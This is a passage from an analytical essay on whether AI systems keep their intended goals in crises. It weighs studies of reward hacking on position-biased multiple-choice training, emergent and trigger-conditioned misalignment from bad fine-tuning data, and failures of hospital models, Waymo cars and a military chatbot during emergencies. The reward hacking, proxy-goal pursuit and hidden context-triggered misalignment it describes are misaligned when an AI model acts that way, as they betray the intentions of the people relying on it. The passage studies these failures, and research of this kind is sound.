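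Scale also helps more with some kinds of knowledge than others. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports how often models made something up when a coding request was impossible to fulfill. For theoretical impossibilities, the rate fell from 84% in models of up to 7 billion parameters to 32% in models of at least 80 billion. For requests that involved software packages nobody had published, it fell only from 100% to 85%. A purchasing agent in a pandemic would need a lot of knowledge of the second kind, such as which suppliers still exist.

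### Why better skills can mean more goal failures

All of these tests measure skill, scored by how often a model reaches the correct answer. The crisis scenario requires skilled systems, since an agent that loses its skills in a crisis cannot competently pursue any goal.

A little arithmetic shows what follows. Let s be the chance that a system stays competent in a distinguishing situation, and g the chance that it follows the proxy goal if it does stay competent. Then

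- the chance of a capability failure is 1 − s,
- the chance of a goal failure is s × g,
- the chance of the intended behavior is s × (1 − g).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a smaller model stays competent in 20% of situations and a larger one in 90%, and that both pursue the wrong goal in 30% of the situations where they stay competent. Moving to the larger model cuts capability failures from 80% to 10% and raises intended behavior from 14% to 63%. Goal failures also rise, from 6% to 27%, because the larger model stays competent in many situations where the smaller one loses competence. To hold goal failures at 6%, the larger model would have to pursue the wrong goal in only about 7% of the situations where it stays competent.

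The larger model could still be the better choice for the hospital. Its capability failure rate is 70 percentage points lower and its goal failure rate is 21 points higher, so it does less harm overall unless a goal failure is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a capability failure. Even if the skeptic is right that scale makes AI systems safer in a crisis, it may not make this scenario less likely. That depends on how fast g falls as s rises, and accuracy tests don't measure g.

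### A test of goals at several sizes

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, come closest to measuring whether larger models keep their goals as well as their skills. They turned school arithmetic problems into multiple-choice questions and trained instruction-tuned models on them with reinforcement learning. They rewarded only correct answers, but the correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

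The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about what guessing would give. It scored 67% after the same training with shuffled options. The low score could mean either that the model had forgotten its arithmetic or that it was doing the arithmetic and ignoring the result, so the researchers also checked the written reasoning. In one example, a model correctly worked out that two juice boxes differed in price by $2, which was option D, and then answered A.

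The table gives the share of test questions on which a model's reasoning supported the correct answer but its choice was wrong, as judged by another language model.

| Model | Parameters | Trained with shuffled options | Trained with the answer always at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 22% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 11% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 6% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 4% | 10% |
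| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 2.5% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 14% | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 9% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2% | 29% |

In the Qwen family, the problem grows with size and then mostly disappears. The smallest model often could not do the arithmetic, the middle two could do it but chose A anyway, and the largest two usually did it and chose accordingly. A stricter check, which looked only for the correct number in the reasoning, gave lower figures and put the peak at 1.5 billion parameters. This pattern is consistent with s rising first and g falling later.

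Among the Llama models, susceptibility only rose with size. The largest one tested, at 8 billion parameters, fell from 82% accuracy to 31% and chose A 94% of the time. A bigger Llama model might have resisted as the bigger Qwen models did, but Mishra and colleagues did not test one. They conclude that size alone does not determine how susceptible a model is.

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a little tuning must be able to restore the intended behavior, and for some models it did. After 200 more training steps with shuffled options, the rate fell from 66% to under 1% in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it was still 11% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

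The larger Qwen models are good evidence for the skeptic. No training question distinguished the two goals, so under the α ≤ ε result training could have ended with either, but these models mostly ended with the intended one. They may have done so because they could already solve most of the problems and had little to gain from a shortcut. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was also good at arithmetic.

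"Choose A" is a very simple goal. Mishra and colleagues also asked their models to choose a career, with killing people for money as option A and honest work as option B. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the biased questions chose killing in 84% of samples, but in none when the researchers swapped the options. It had learned to pick option A, not to favor violence. A proxy goal such as keeping stockrooms full takes planning to pursue, and models might acquire or resist it at quite different sizes than they would a habit of choosing A.

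### When training cannot tell two policies apart

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, offer a simple account of how training settles between policies that earn the same reward. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i has weight wᵢ and earns an average reward rᵢ in training. The weights come from adjustable scores ηᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to e^ηᵢ. If training follows the gradient of the mixture's average reward R, each score changes at the rate

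wᵢ(rᵢ − R).

Policies that earn less than the best die out. Now take two policies, i and j, that both earn the highest reward r*. The logarithm of the ratio wᵢ/wⱼ changes at the rate

(wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − R).

While R is below r*, this is positive whenever wᵢ is larger than wⱼ. Training therefore widens any lead one policy had at the start, even though the reward does not favor that policy.

This can support either side, because reinforcement learning that cannot distinguish the intended goal from a proxy will strengthen whichever one a larger model is more inclined toward after pretraining. Real models do not consist of fixed policies, so this is at best a rough guide.

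In their main experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built the failure into a small model by teaching it to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly when a question was labeled A and refused when it was labeled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labeled A. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero. A model with 27 billion parameters also dropped to zero accuracy on the label left out of this training, so the larger size did not prevent a failure that was already built in.

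Most of these failures were refusals, and a system that refuses to order masks is not pursuing a proxy goal. One variant comes closer to the pursuit of a proxy goal, because its unhelpful character gave the letter after the correct one, which it could do reliably only by solving the problem. Reinforcement learning on one label again worsened performance on the other.

Another experiment labeled questions by year. The model contained three policies, which worked on questions dated up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions fixed performance on each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. Similarly, a developer who retrains a system after every emergency could find that each repair covers only the last one. The experiment makes this look more inevitable than it is, because the researchers gave the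 model no policy that worked on 2027 questions, and a real model might well have one.

### Larger models may learn bad lessons more broadly

The skeptic assumes that g falls as models grow. Research on emergent misalignment gives some reason to doubt this. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code without saying so, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

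In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and trained copies on secure code for comparison. GPT-4o showed the effect. Only two of the open models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. Across all 13 models, the strength of the effect correlated with size at 0.67, although GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate.

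The size at which the effect appears seems to depend on the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and describes the effect as robust across model sizes. Schreiber and Goldstein themselves mention a study using medical data in which a model with 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time and one with 8 billion at most 9%. Domingues and colleagues also warn that common tests can count a loss of capability as misalignment, so they measure the two separately. Comparisons by size should do the same, since a small model damaged by training may give alarming answers simply because it has lost capability.

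These experiments used bad training data, whereas in goal misgeneralization the training signal is correct. They bear on the crisis scenario indirectly, because they suggest that larger models draw broader conclusions from narrow training. This could also help the skeptic, since large models may generalize just as broadly from good training. Schreiber and Goldstein could also have avoided the effect in five of the seven training runs that produced it in open models by stopping early, with at least 90% of the coding task already learned.

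In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined whether mixing in good data, or adding it afterward, removes the problem. They trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model answered ordinary questions normally and did as well as the original on a test of truthfulness. It never gave a misaligned answer when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the road trip was changed to a fishing trip.

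Training GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation had a larger hidden effect. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 22% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt told it to format them as Python code. Good training worked better when it came after the insecure code. With 10,000 examples of good conduct added, only 0.41% of answers in the Python format were misaligned, compared with none from the original model.

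In these cases the models keep their skill but their conduct changes with the setting, roughly as premise 2 describes. But the settings that set off bad behavior resembled the bad training data, and an unprecedented crisis may resemble nothing in it. The finding matters most when the training data includes bad behavior in emergencies. If the mask agent learned from purchasing records in which staff hoarded supplies during every bad flu season, a pandemic could work like the fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues did not compare models by size, so we can't tell from their results whether larger ones are more prone to this.

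### Understanding what people want

The skeptic can also reply that larger models are better at working out what people mean. A small model might take "keep the hospitals supplied" literally and fill every stockroom, while a large one would realize that the authority wants the masks to be worn. Assistants are also trained heavily to do what users ask. If they learn to pursue what people intend, better understanding directly lowers g.

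There is some evidence that larger models keep their goals better. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that they stay closer to an assigned character over long conversations, and that they lose less of their ability to follow other instructions while playing it. But even the largest models drifted, and they did so faster in conversations with a task to complete, which make up most of a deployed agent's work.

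A model can understand an intention without acting on it. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model worked out the right answer but still chose A, and the dispatcher model in the previous section could still recite its charter after it had stopped following it. A large model understands very well both what people intend and what they will approve of, so the reply depends on which of the two training taught it to do.

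The skeptic also tends to credit size with improvements that may come from later training. In Kamijo and colleagues' test, instruction tuning raised the share of problems that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could still solve from 8% to 48%, but did nothing for the 0.5-billion-parameter model. It made almost no difference to Llama at 8 billion parameters but a large difference at 70 billion. Size and later training seem to reinforce each other in that test. In Zhang and colleagues' test with flipped labels, by contrast, base and instruction-tuned Qwen models did about equally well once they could do the task at all.

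Both of those tests concern skill. To study conduct, Schreiber and Goldstein trained two versions of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, the base model and the one its developer had trained further. On a ten-point scale of alignment, training on insecure code rather than secure code lowered the further-trained version's score by 3.1 and 4.4 points in the two runs, and the base version's by 1.3 and 2.3. Across their models, those that started out better behaved lost more, even after the researchers allowed for size. Good later training may therefore give a model more good conduct that it can lose, but these models could also be more sensitive to any further training.

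None of these experiments varies model size and later training separately while recording which of two goals a model pursues. Researchers could run the dispatcher experiment on base and instruction-tuned models of several sizes, using a shortage to put the two goals in conflict. Until somebody does, the skeptic's best evidence that g falls with size is that two Qwen models learned not to choose A. An organization that runs a smaller model to save money could not rely on that evidence.

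## What AI failures in past crises looked like

COVID-19 disrupted many working AI systems within a few months, so it is the obvious place to look for signs of the crisis scenario. Forecasts were wrong, alarms went off too often and risk scores became less accurate, but the skeptic says no system seemed to be pursuing a goal of its own. If crises mostly make systems less competent, premise 2 looks doubtful, because it requires systems to stay competent while following a proxy goal.

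The best-documented cases come from hospitals, which record both a model's predictions and what happened to the patients. These cases support the skeptic less than one might expect, partly because it is unclear how much worse the models' predictions became.

### Hospital models during the pandemic

Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and alerts staff when the risk is high. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts from November 2019 to April 2020, with at most one per patient per day. They aligned the hospitals' timelines by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

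Three weeks before that date, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day, and 9% of patients triggered an alert. Three weeks after it, they had 35% fewer patients (6,634) but 43% more alerts (1,363 a day), and 21% of patients triggered one.

Part of that rise came from having fewer patients. Hospitals had canceled planned operations, which kept many of their healthier patients away. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 daily alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have brought the rate to 14%, a little under half of the rise. The drop in patients doesn't explain the other 410 alerts a day.

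The model may have been giving more false alarms, or more of the patients may have been seriously ill. Wong and colleagues cite a finding that more than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. They did not measure the model's accuracy, so their counts cannot show which explanation is right. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many, but correct alerts can also overwhelm an overstretched ward.

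Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, measured the accuracy of models that predicted, before an operation, whether a patient would die in the hospital. For the study, they used the records of 136,377 surgical patients at a Munich university hospital to build two kinds of model, XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees) and a neural network. They tested the models only on past records, so the results do not show failures of a system in use.

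Their main measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

XGBoost, trained on pre-pandemic data, scored 0.951 on other pre-pandemic patients and 0.914 on patients from the first wave, in April and May 2020. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked the two wrongly about 5% of the time before the pandemic and 9% during the first wave. The neural network fell from 0.942 to 0.914. These losses are modest, and they are uncertain because only 22 of the first-wave patients died. The 95% confidence intervals for XGBoost's two scores overlap. Without any retraining, XGBoost recovered to 0.944 by the second wave.

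False alarms increased more noticeably. At a fixed threshold, XGBoost wrongly flagged 7% of survivors before the pandemic and 11% in the first wave, when patients were older and sicker. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms, fell by about half.

The worst score, 0.747, came from a neural network that the researchers had updated with first-wave data and then tested on patients from the following months. Andonov and colleagues conclude that developers should not retrain too early, since the changes may be temporary. The advice is sensible, but this result is weak evidence for it. First-wave patients made up only 2% of the new training data, and the 95% interval around 0.747 runs from 0.608 to 0.887. The updated network may also simply have been a worse model, since it scored 0.877 on held-out patients from its own training period, compared with 0.942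 for the original.

The best evidence on a system in everyday use is *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025). The US Veterans Health Administration uses this algorithm to estimate which of more than 5 million veterans will die or go to the hospital within 90 days. Of the veterans in the top 10%, whom several of its offices treat as high-risk, 18.3% died or went to the hospital after the December 2016 scores, but only 14.3% after the December 2020 scores. Kolla and colleagues call this a decline in performance and link it to the pandemic.

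Most of the decline has a more innocent cause. The high-risk group is always the top 10%, and the share of all veterans who died or went to the hospital fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. In both years, the group contained about 48% of those veterans. The share of the group who died or went to the hospital is therefore

- for the 2016 scores, 0.48 × 3.8% ÷ 10% ≈ 18%,
- for the 2020 scores, 0.48 × 3.0% ÷ 10% ≈ 14%.

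By this measure, the algorithm identified the veterans most at risk about as well as before. It produced more false positives because it flagged the same number of people, but fewer of them needed hospital care.

New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* reports a clearer loss of skill in an algorithm that identifies the sickest cancer patients so that doctors can talk to them about end-of-life care. During the pandemic, the algorithm was 30% less likely to identify a patient who needed that conversation. The skeptic is right that some systems lost competence, but the two largest studies, of the sepsis alerts and the veterans' scores, do not establish that those systems did.

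### Systems that acted

All of these models produced a number, and people made the decisions. Ordering software is closer to the scenario because it chooses what to buy. Futurism reports that during the pandemic, an online retailer's AI ordered stock that no longer matched what was selling. The article quotes a marketing consultant who describes demand jumping within a week from toilet paper to puzzles and gym equipment. The retailer's system probably still had the goal of meeting demand but predicted demand badly, which would be a capability failure. The anecdote is weak evidence because it is one sentence long and doesn't name the company.

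A better-documented case is the San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025. Traffic lights went out across the city, and driverless Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Mijares Torres's *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. The company says they crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts more emphasis on the cars losing contact with their remote operators, since the outage also knocked out cellular networks.

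This failure happened because many cars followed a sensible rule at once and overloaded the people who had to answer their confirmation checks. Waymo had introduced the checks early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. Neither side's account fits this very well. The cars had not quite lost competence, since the 7,000 crossings show they could still drive, and they had not picked up a proxy goal in training. Asking only whether systems lost their skills or changed their goals leaves out failures like this one, which might be quite common among fleets of identical agents.

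Part of the case resembles the scenario. Practice with small disruptions had not shown how the cars would behave in a large one, much as a mask-ordering agent could handle every bad flu season and still hoard in a pandemic. Waymo also planned to fix the problem by giving its cars more information about outages, which suggests that only a small change was needed. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, needing only a small change would count toward goal misgeneralization if the behavior had served an unintended goal. But the cars were taking a precaution their designers wanted.

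### Language models in the war with Iran

The most serious reported failure of a deployed language model in a crisis happened in spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. An intelligence report that circulated across the US military said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. US forces prepared to board the ship but called the operation off when officials found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN broke the story in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). It relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said that the report "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). *How An AI Chatbot Seemingly 'Almost Started A War'* (Greenbaum, 2026) reports that the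 analyst had used the chatbot to combine public information with secret signals intelligence, and that aircraft were already on their way when the operation was called off.

This seems to be a capability failure, in which the chatbot got a fact wrong. No published detail favors the alternative explanation, that the chatbot gave a dramatic finding because training rewards answers people like and an analyst may well like drama. Chatbots also misidentify things in peacetime, so the war may have made this error much more dangerous without making it more likely.

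Tests of chatbots on wartime news have had mixed results. The British fact-checking organization Full Fact (2026) asked several models about online fakes and false claims, including claims about wars. Multiple models repeated misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published its findings. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports better results from a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. They did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

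These results are evidence against the idea that language models become unreliable when the news is unusual. But they only cover answering questions, and an agent that orders supplies or moves money could answer every question correctly and still pursue the wrong goal. Evidence about how such agents behave under pressure comes almost entirely from simulations.

### Why a wrong goal can look like a lost skill

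The comparison that Langosco and colleagues make between goal-seeking and fixed-rule explanations shows why the cases above are so hard to classify. Many goals and many rules could explain a system's path, τ, so they average over each:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R,

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible rules d,

where η is the weight each goal or rule has before anyone looks at the path. In their small grid world, an agent that walked to the right place looked just as goal-seeking as one that walked to the wrong place, which is why their definition also requires low reward.

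The method works because a path has many steps. An aimless rule could produce one step toward a particular square by chance, but it is unlikely to produce a long series of them from different starting points. A sepsis model produces only one score per patient. Any pattern of scores can be explained by a fixed rule that produces it or by a goal that it serves perfectly. Unless one explanation already seemed more plausible, the scores give little reason to choose between them. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the two failures are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a system learns from labeled examples, as most medical prediction models do.

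The failures of several tools built to detect COVID-19 can be described as either lost competence or competence at the wrong task. MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* reports that many developers unknowingly used scans of children as their examples of patients without the disease, so their models learned to recognize children. These models may be very good at that task even though they are bad at finding COVID-19. Another model learned to predict severe illness from whether the patient was lying down, and others relied on the font that a hospital used to label its scans. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* lists a study of such shortcuts among its examples of goal misgeneralization.

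The sepsis model could be a similar case. It may have learned to detect patients who were getting worse for any reason, which before 2020 might have been nearly the same as detecting sepsis. During the pandemic, it would then have still been good at detecting such patients, but they would have been the wrong target. This is speculation, but the alert counts fit this explanation about as well as they fit a model that had stopped working or one that was working properly.

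An experiment could usually show whether a system that acts made a mistake or pursued the wrong goal. Suppose the mask agent orders ten times as many masks as its hospitals need. It may have forecast demand badly, or its goal may be to fill the stockrooms. An investigator could give it the correct forecast and cut off its usual supplier. If bad forecasting was the problem, the order should shrink to a sensible size, but if the agent was trying to fill the stockrooms, it would look for another supplier and keep buying. Hardly anyone has time to run such a test during an emergency, and by the time it ends, the company may have changed the system. So people tend to record that the AI ordered too many masks without establishing why.

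### How much the record proves

Skeptics point out that past crises have produced no confirmed case of a deployed system competently pursuing the wrong goal. A likelihood ratio measures how much this evidence should change anyone's mind. It is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio far below 1 means the evidence counts heavily against the hypothesis, while a ratio of 1 leaves the hypothesis's probability unchanged.

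Let H be the hypothesis that AI agents are prone to this kind of failure in a crisis, and E the absence of any confirmed case so far. If H is false, E is close to certain. If H is true, E depends on how many past systems could have displayed the failure and whether anyone would have recognized it. Suppose k systems chose actions during a crisis. If H is true, each had a chance q of following a proxy goal, and investigators had a chance d of recognizing it when it happened. Treating the systems as independent, the likelihood ratio is about

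(1 − qd)ᵏ.

The retailer's software and Waymo's fleet are the two cases that count, so k = 2. With q = 0.3 and d = 0.2, both invented for illustration, the ratio is 0.94² ≈ 0.88. Someone who gave H a 20% chance before looking at the record should now give it about 18%. The hospital models add almost no evidence, because they chose no actions and so could hardly have displayed a goal whether or not H is true.

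A skeptic might object that k = 2 is far too low, because thousands of programs were setting prices, bidding for advertisements and trading shares in 2020, and nobody reported that any of them had acquired strange goals. But very few people were in a position to notice. Jay Schuren, a data scientist at the software company DataRobot, complained in March 2020 that not enough businesses monitored their models in real time (Fortune, 2020), and monitoring a model is much easier than diagnosing its goal. With 1,000 such programs and a recognition chance of 1 in 10,000, the ratio is about 0.97. Many of those programs also pursued explicit targets written by programmers, so q would be close to zero for them even if more general agents were prone to the failure.

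Rose Hadshar's *Review* reaches much the same position without the arithmetic. She finds it unclear whether the evidence for goal misgeneralization is weak because it will not affect AI systems, or because it will appear only in systems more goal-directed than those of 2023.

A ratio near 1 doesn't support the proponent's case either. The sepsis alerts and the false intelligence report show that AI can fail at a very bad moment, but such failures are about equally likely whether or not agents keep their intended goals. The record is more useful for predicting capability failures. After COVID-19, a hospital has good reason to expect more alarms, and possibly less accurate ones, in the next pandemic.

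If investigators had carefully examined 50 acting systems after a crisis and found no case, the same formula, with the same q and d, would give a ratio of 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05, and the 20% would fall to about 1%. Companies now deploy far more agents than they did in 2020, so the next large emergency could come close to such a test if they keep detailed logs and let somebody study them. Fifty copies of one model would count for much less than fifty different systems, because the copies would probably all behave alike.

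### Whether developers would have rejected such systems

The skeptic can also explain the lack of cases by arguing that systems with badly wrong goals are seldom deployed. Hadshar gives the example of a model trained to identify malignant skin tumors in photographs. Malignant tumors in its training data often appeared next to a ruler, so the model learned to look for rulers. It then fails to identify malignant tumors in more varied photographs, and developers can notice this poor accuracy before release.

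The argument works well for rulers, because developers can easily get photographs without them. But a developer in 2018 had no data from patients in the 2020 pandemic. Kolla and colleagues found no significant decline in the performance of the veterans' algorithm between 2016 and 2018, and the Veterans Health Administration put it into use in January 2019. False positives rose later. The arithmetic above shows that the rise had mostly innocent causes, but it illustrates how every test available before release can miss a change. Waymo's confirmation checks had likewise worked in smaller outages, which were the only real-world tests available.

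The argument also depends on poor results preventing deployment. MIT Technology Review describes two reviews of COVID-19 tools, one covering 232 algorithms and the other 415. The reviewers judged none fit for clinical use, yet hospitals were already using a few. Laure Wynants, who led one of the reviews, could not find out which tools were in use, partly because some hospitals had signed nondisclosure agreements. Developers and doctors had hurried because people were dying. A crisis can therefore weaken the screening of new systems just when the scenario makes screening most important.

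The assumption that a wrong goal brings poor accuracy is doubtful for agents. The CoinRun agent ran and jumped as well as ever while it ignored the coin. If two goals lead to the same actions in every situation a developer tests, passing the tests gives no evidence about which of the two goals the agent has, however many tests there are.

Hadshar's argument is still a reason to discount much of the risk. Developers will catch most of the crude proxy goals, which cause trouble in ordinary conditions. They will miss goals that cause trouble only in unusual conditions, and a particular crisis may never produce the conditions that would trigger a particular goal. But if a system has learned such a goal, years of good behavior before a crisis are no evidence that it will behave well during one. To catch these goals before release, developers would have to simulate the emergency and watch what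 their agents do.

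## How language-model agents fail when the stakes rise

Several teams have put language-model agents through simulated emergencies, though none set out to find a proxy goal. Because these agents choose actions, their failures can show whether they keep pursuing the same wrong result, which a single risk score cannot show. The skeptic expects an agent under strain to lose track of its task, contradict itself and do something different on every attempt. That would count against both premise 2 and premise 3.

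### How much of an error is random

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give this view its best support. They asked models the same questions many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. If a hospital needs 1,000 masks and an agent orders 1,500 every time, the error is all bias. If it orders 500 on one attempt and 1,500 on the next, the error is all variance. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 when a model repeats exactly the same mistakes and 1 when its mistakes have no consistent part. (For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.)

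The measure is relevant to the crisis scenario because a competent system with the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time. The CoinRun agent ran to the right-hand end in level after level, so nearly all of its error was bias.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, tried to repair real software, and answered questions about safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers per question.

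On every task, errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently on nearly every attempt, which is hard to reconcile with a settled goal of staying switched on. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers controlled for difficulty by comparing answers to the same question, split at the median length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more random. Telling models to reason for longer, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence in all but one of them.

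A crisis would probably make an agent's tasks longer. Reordering masks from the usual supplier takes a few steps, while finding a new supplier during a shortage might take dozens. If the pattern holds in a crisis, the agent's extra mistakes should be mostly random.

The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less random on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence (the share of error due to variance rather than bias) stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Both bias and variance shrank as models grew, but on the hardest questions variance shrank more slowly, so it made up more of the remaining error.

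The researchers also built a toy version of a goal-seeking system. They took a bowl-shaped function,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

whose lowest point is b, and recorded a simple program as it stepped downhill from many starting points. They then trained transformers (the kind of network behind language models) of several sizes to predict each next step, and let them take their own steps from new starting points. Larger models reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it reliably. Premise 2 needs the reverse, a system whose skills hold up while its goal goes astray.

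But this experiment had only one objective, and the test used the same target as training, so it could not have revealed a proxy goal. Testing the CoinRun agent only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end would not have revealed one either.

### What the measure leaves out

Critics object that error-incoherence differs from incoherence in the ordinary sense because it describes only the makeup of a model's errors, not how often they occur. A model that makes one random mistake in a million attempts has an error-incoherence of 1, though it is extremely effective, while a broken program that always prints the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0. A model could therefore pursue a harmful goal quite reliably and still have a high score if its remaining mistakes were random enough.

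Another objection is that the experiments don't show why longer reasoning goes with more random errors. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two answers, while a long one can support several. Longer responses would then vary more in their answers whichever model wrote them, even when researchers compare responses to the same question. The correlation would be real, but it would come from the questions and be weak evidence about how AI systems fail.

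Critics also complain that the measure combines several kinds of failure. Suppose the mask agent is 40 steps into a negotiation and sends a whole shipment to one hospital. It may have lost track of an early instruction to share supplies, never checked which hospitals were short, or known both things and weighed them badly. One proposed test is to repeat the instruction just before the decision, and then to give the agent an easy way to look up the shortages. If neither changes the decision, the problem is probably what the agent is trying to achieve. All three failures can raise variance, but only the third has much to do with a proxy goal.

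The choice of tasks is the more serious limitation for the crisis scenario. Nearly all of the tasks have a known right answer, and none was likely to separate an intended goal from a proxy. A model that consistently gets a chemistry question wrong has probably misunderstood some chemistry. The experiments therefore mostly measure how random capability failures are, and provide little evidence about g, the chance that a system follows the proxy goal if it stays competent.

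Hägele and colleagues give a related warning. They split bias into two parts,

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec,

where bias_mesa is the average gap between a model's behavior and its training objective, and bias_spec is the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe that their tasks had little of the second kind. Where developers specify the objective badly, they worry that it would come to dominate, because the other sources of error shrink as models become more capable. A proxy goal learned from a correct reward would belong to bias_mesa, which could look small in testing and become large in a crisis.

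The results still give the skeptic some support. If current models commonly had strong goals of their own, we might expect persistent, repeated errors somewhere in such varied tasks, especially the long ones. Hägele and colleagues call their results "a piece of evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of an untrained goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. The comparison to accidents seems fair for the systems they tested under ordinary conditions.

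### When random errors cancel and when they add up

Suppose that 90% of each agent's error really is random. Whether this protects anyone depends on how the errors of many agents combine.

Let each of 1,000 hospitals need one truckload of masks, and let each hospital's agent order 0.1 truckloads too many on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. For a single agent,

- bias² = 0.1² = 0.01,
- variance = 0.3² = 0.09,
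- error = 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, of which variance is 90%.

If the random errors of all 1,000 agents are independent, the variance of their average order is 0.09 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00009, while bias² is still 0.01. Variance then makes up 0.00009 ÷ 0.01009, or about 0.9%, of the error in the average. An auditor who examined one agent would see mostly noise, but the suppliers would face a steady excess of about 100 truckloads, give or take 9 or 10.

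Hägele and colleagues found the same effect when they averaged answers from o4-mini in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias did not change. They present averaging as a way to make a model more consistent, but note that it is often impractical for agents, which usually can't undo an action and try again. When many agents buy from the same suppliers, however, the market adds up their orders even if nobody planned it.

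Averaging is the right model for quantities that pool, such as total demand for masks, total lending or the load on a power grid. Harms that stay where they happen add up instead, because one hospital's surplus of masks doesn't help patients at another that ordered too few. If the harm at each hospital grows with the square of its error, the expected total is 1,000 × 0.10 = 100 units, and 90 of those are separate accidents caused by the random part of the errors.

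Sometimes one agent's accident is enough to set off a disaster. If each of 1,000 independent agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting one off, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

A high share of random error helps the skeptic less than it seems to. Where the agents' effects add up, random errors tend to cancel, so the outcome depends on the absolute size of the bias, and even a small bias can dominate once there are enough agents. Random errors also cancel less well if different models tend to err together. Where effects stay separate, random errors can cause most of the damage, but that would be a wave of capability failures rather than many systems pursuing the wrong goals at once.

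### Breaking a rule to finish the job

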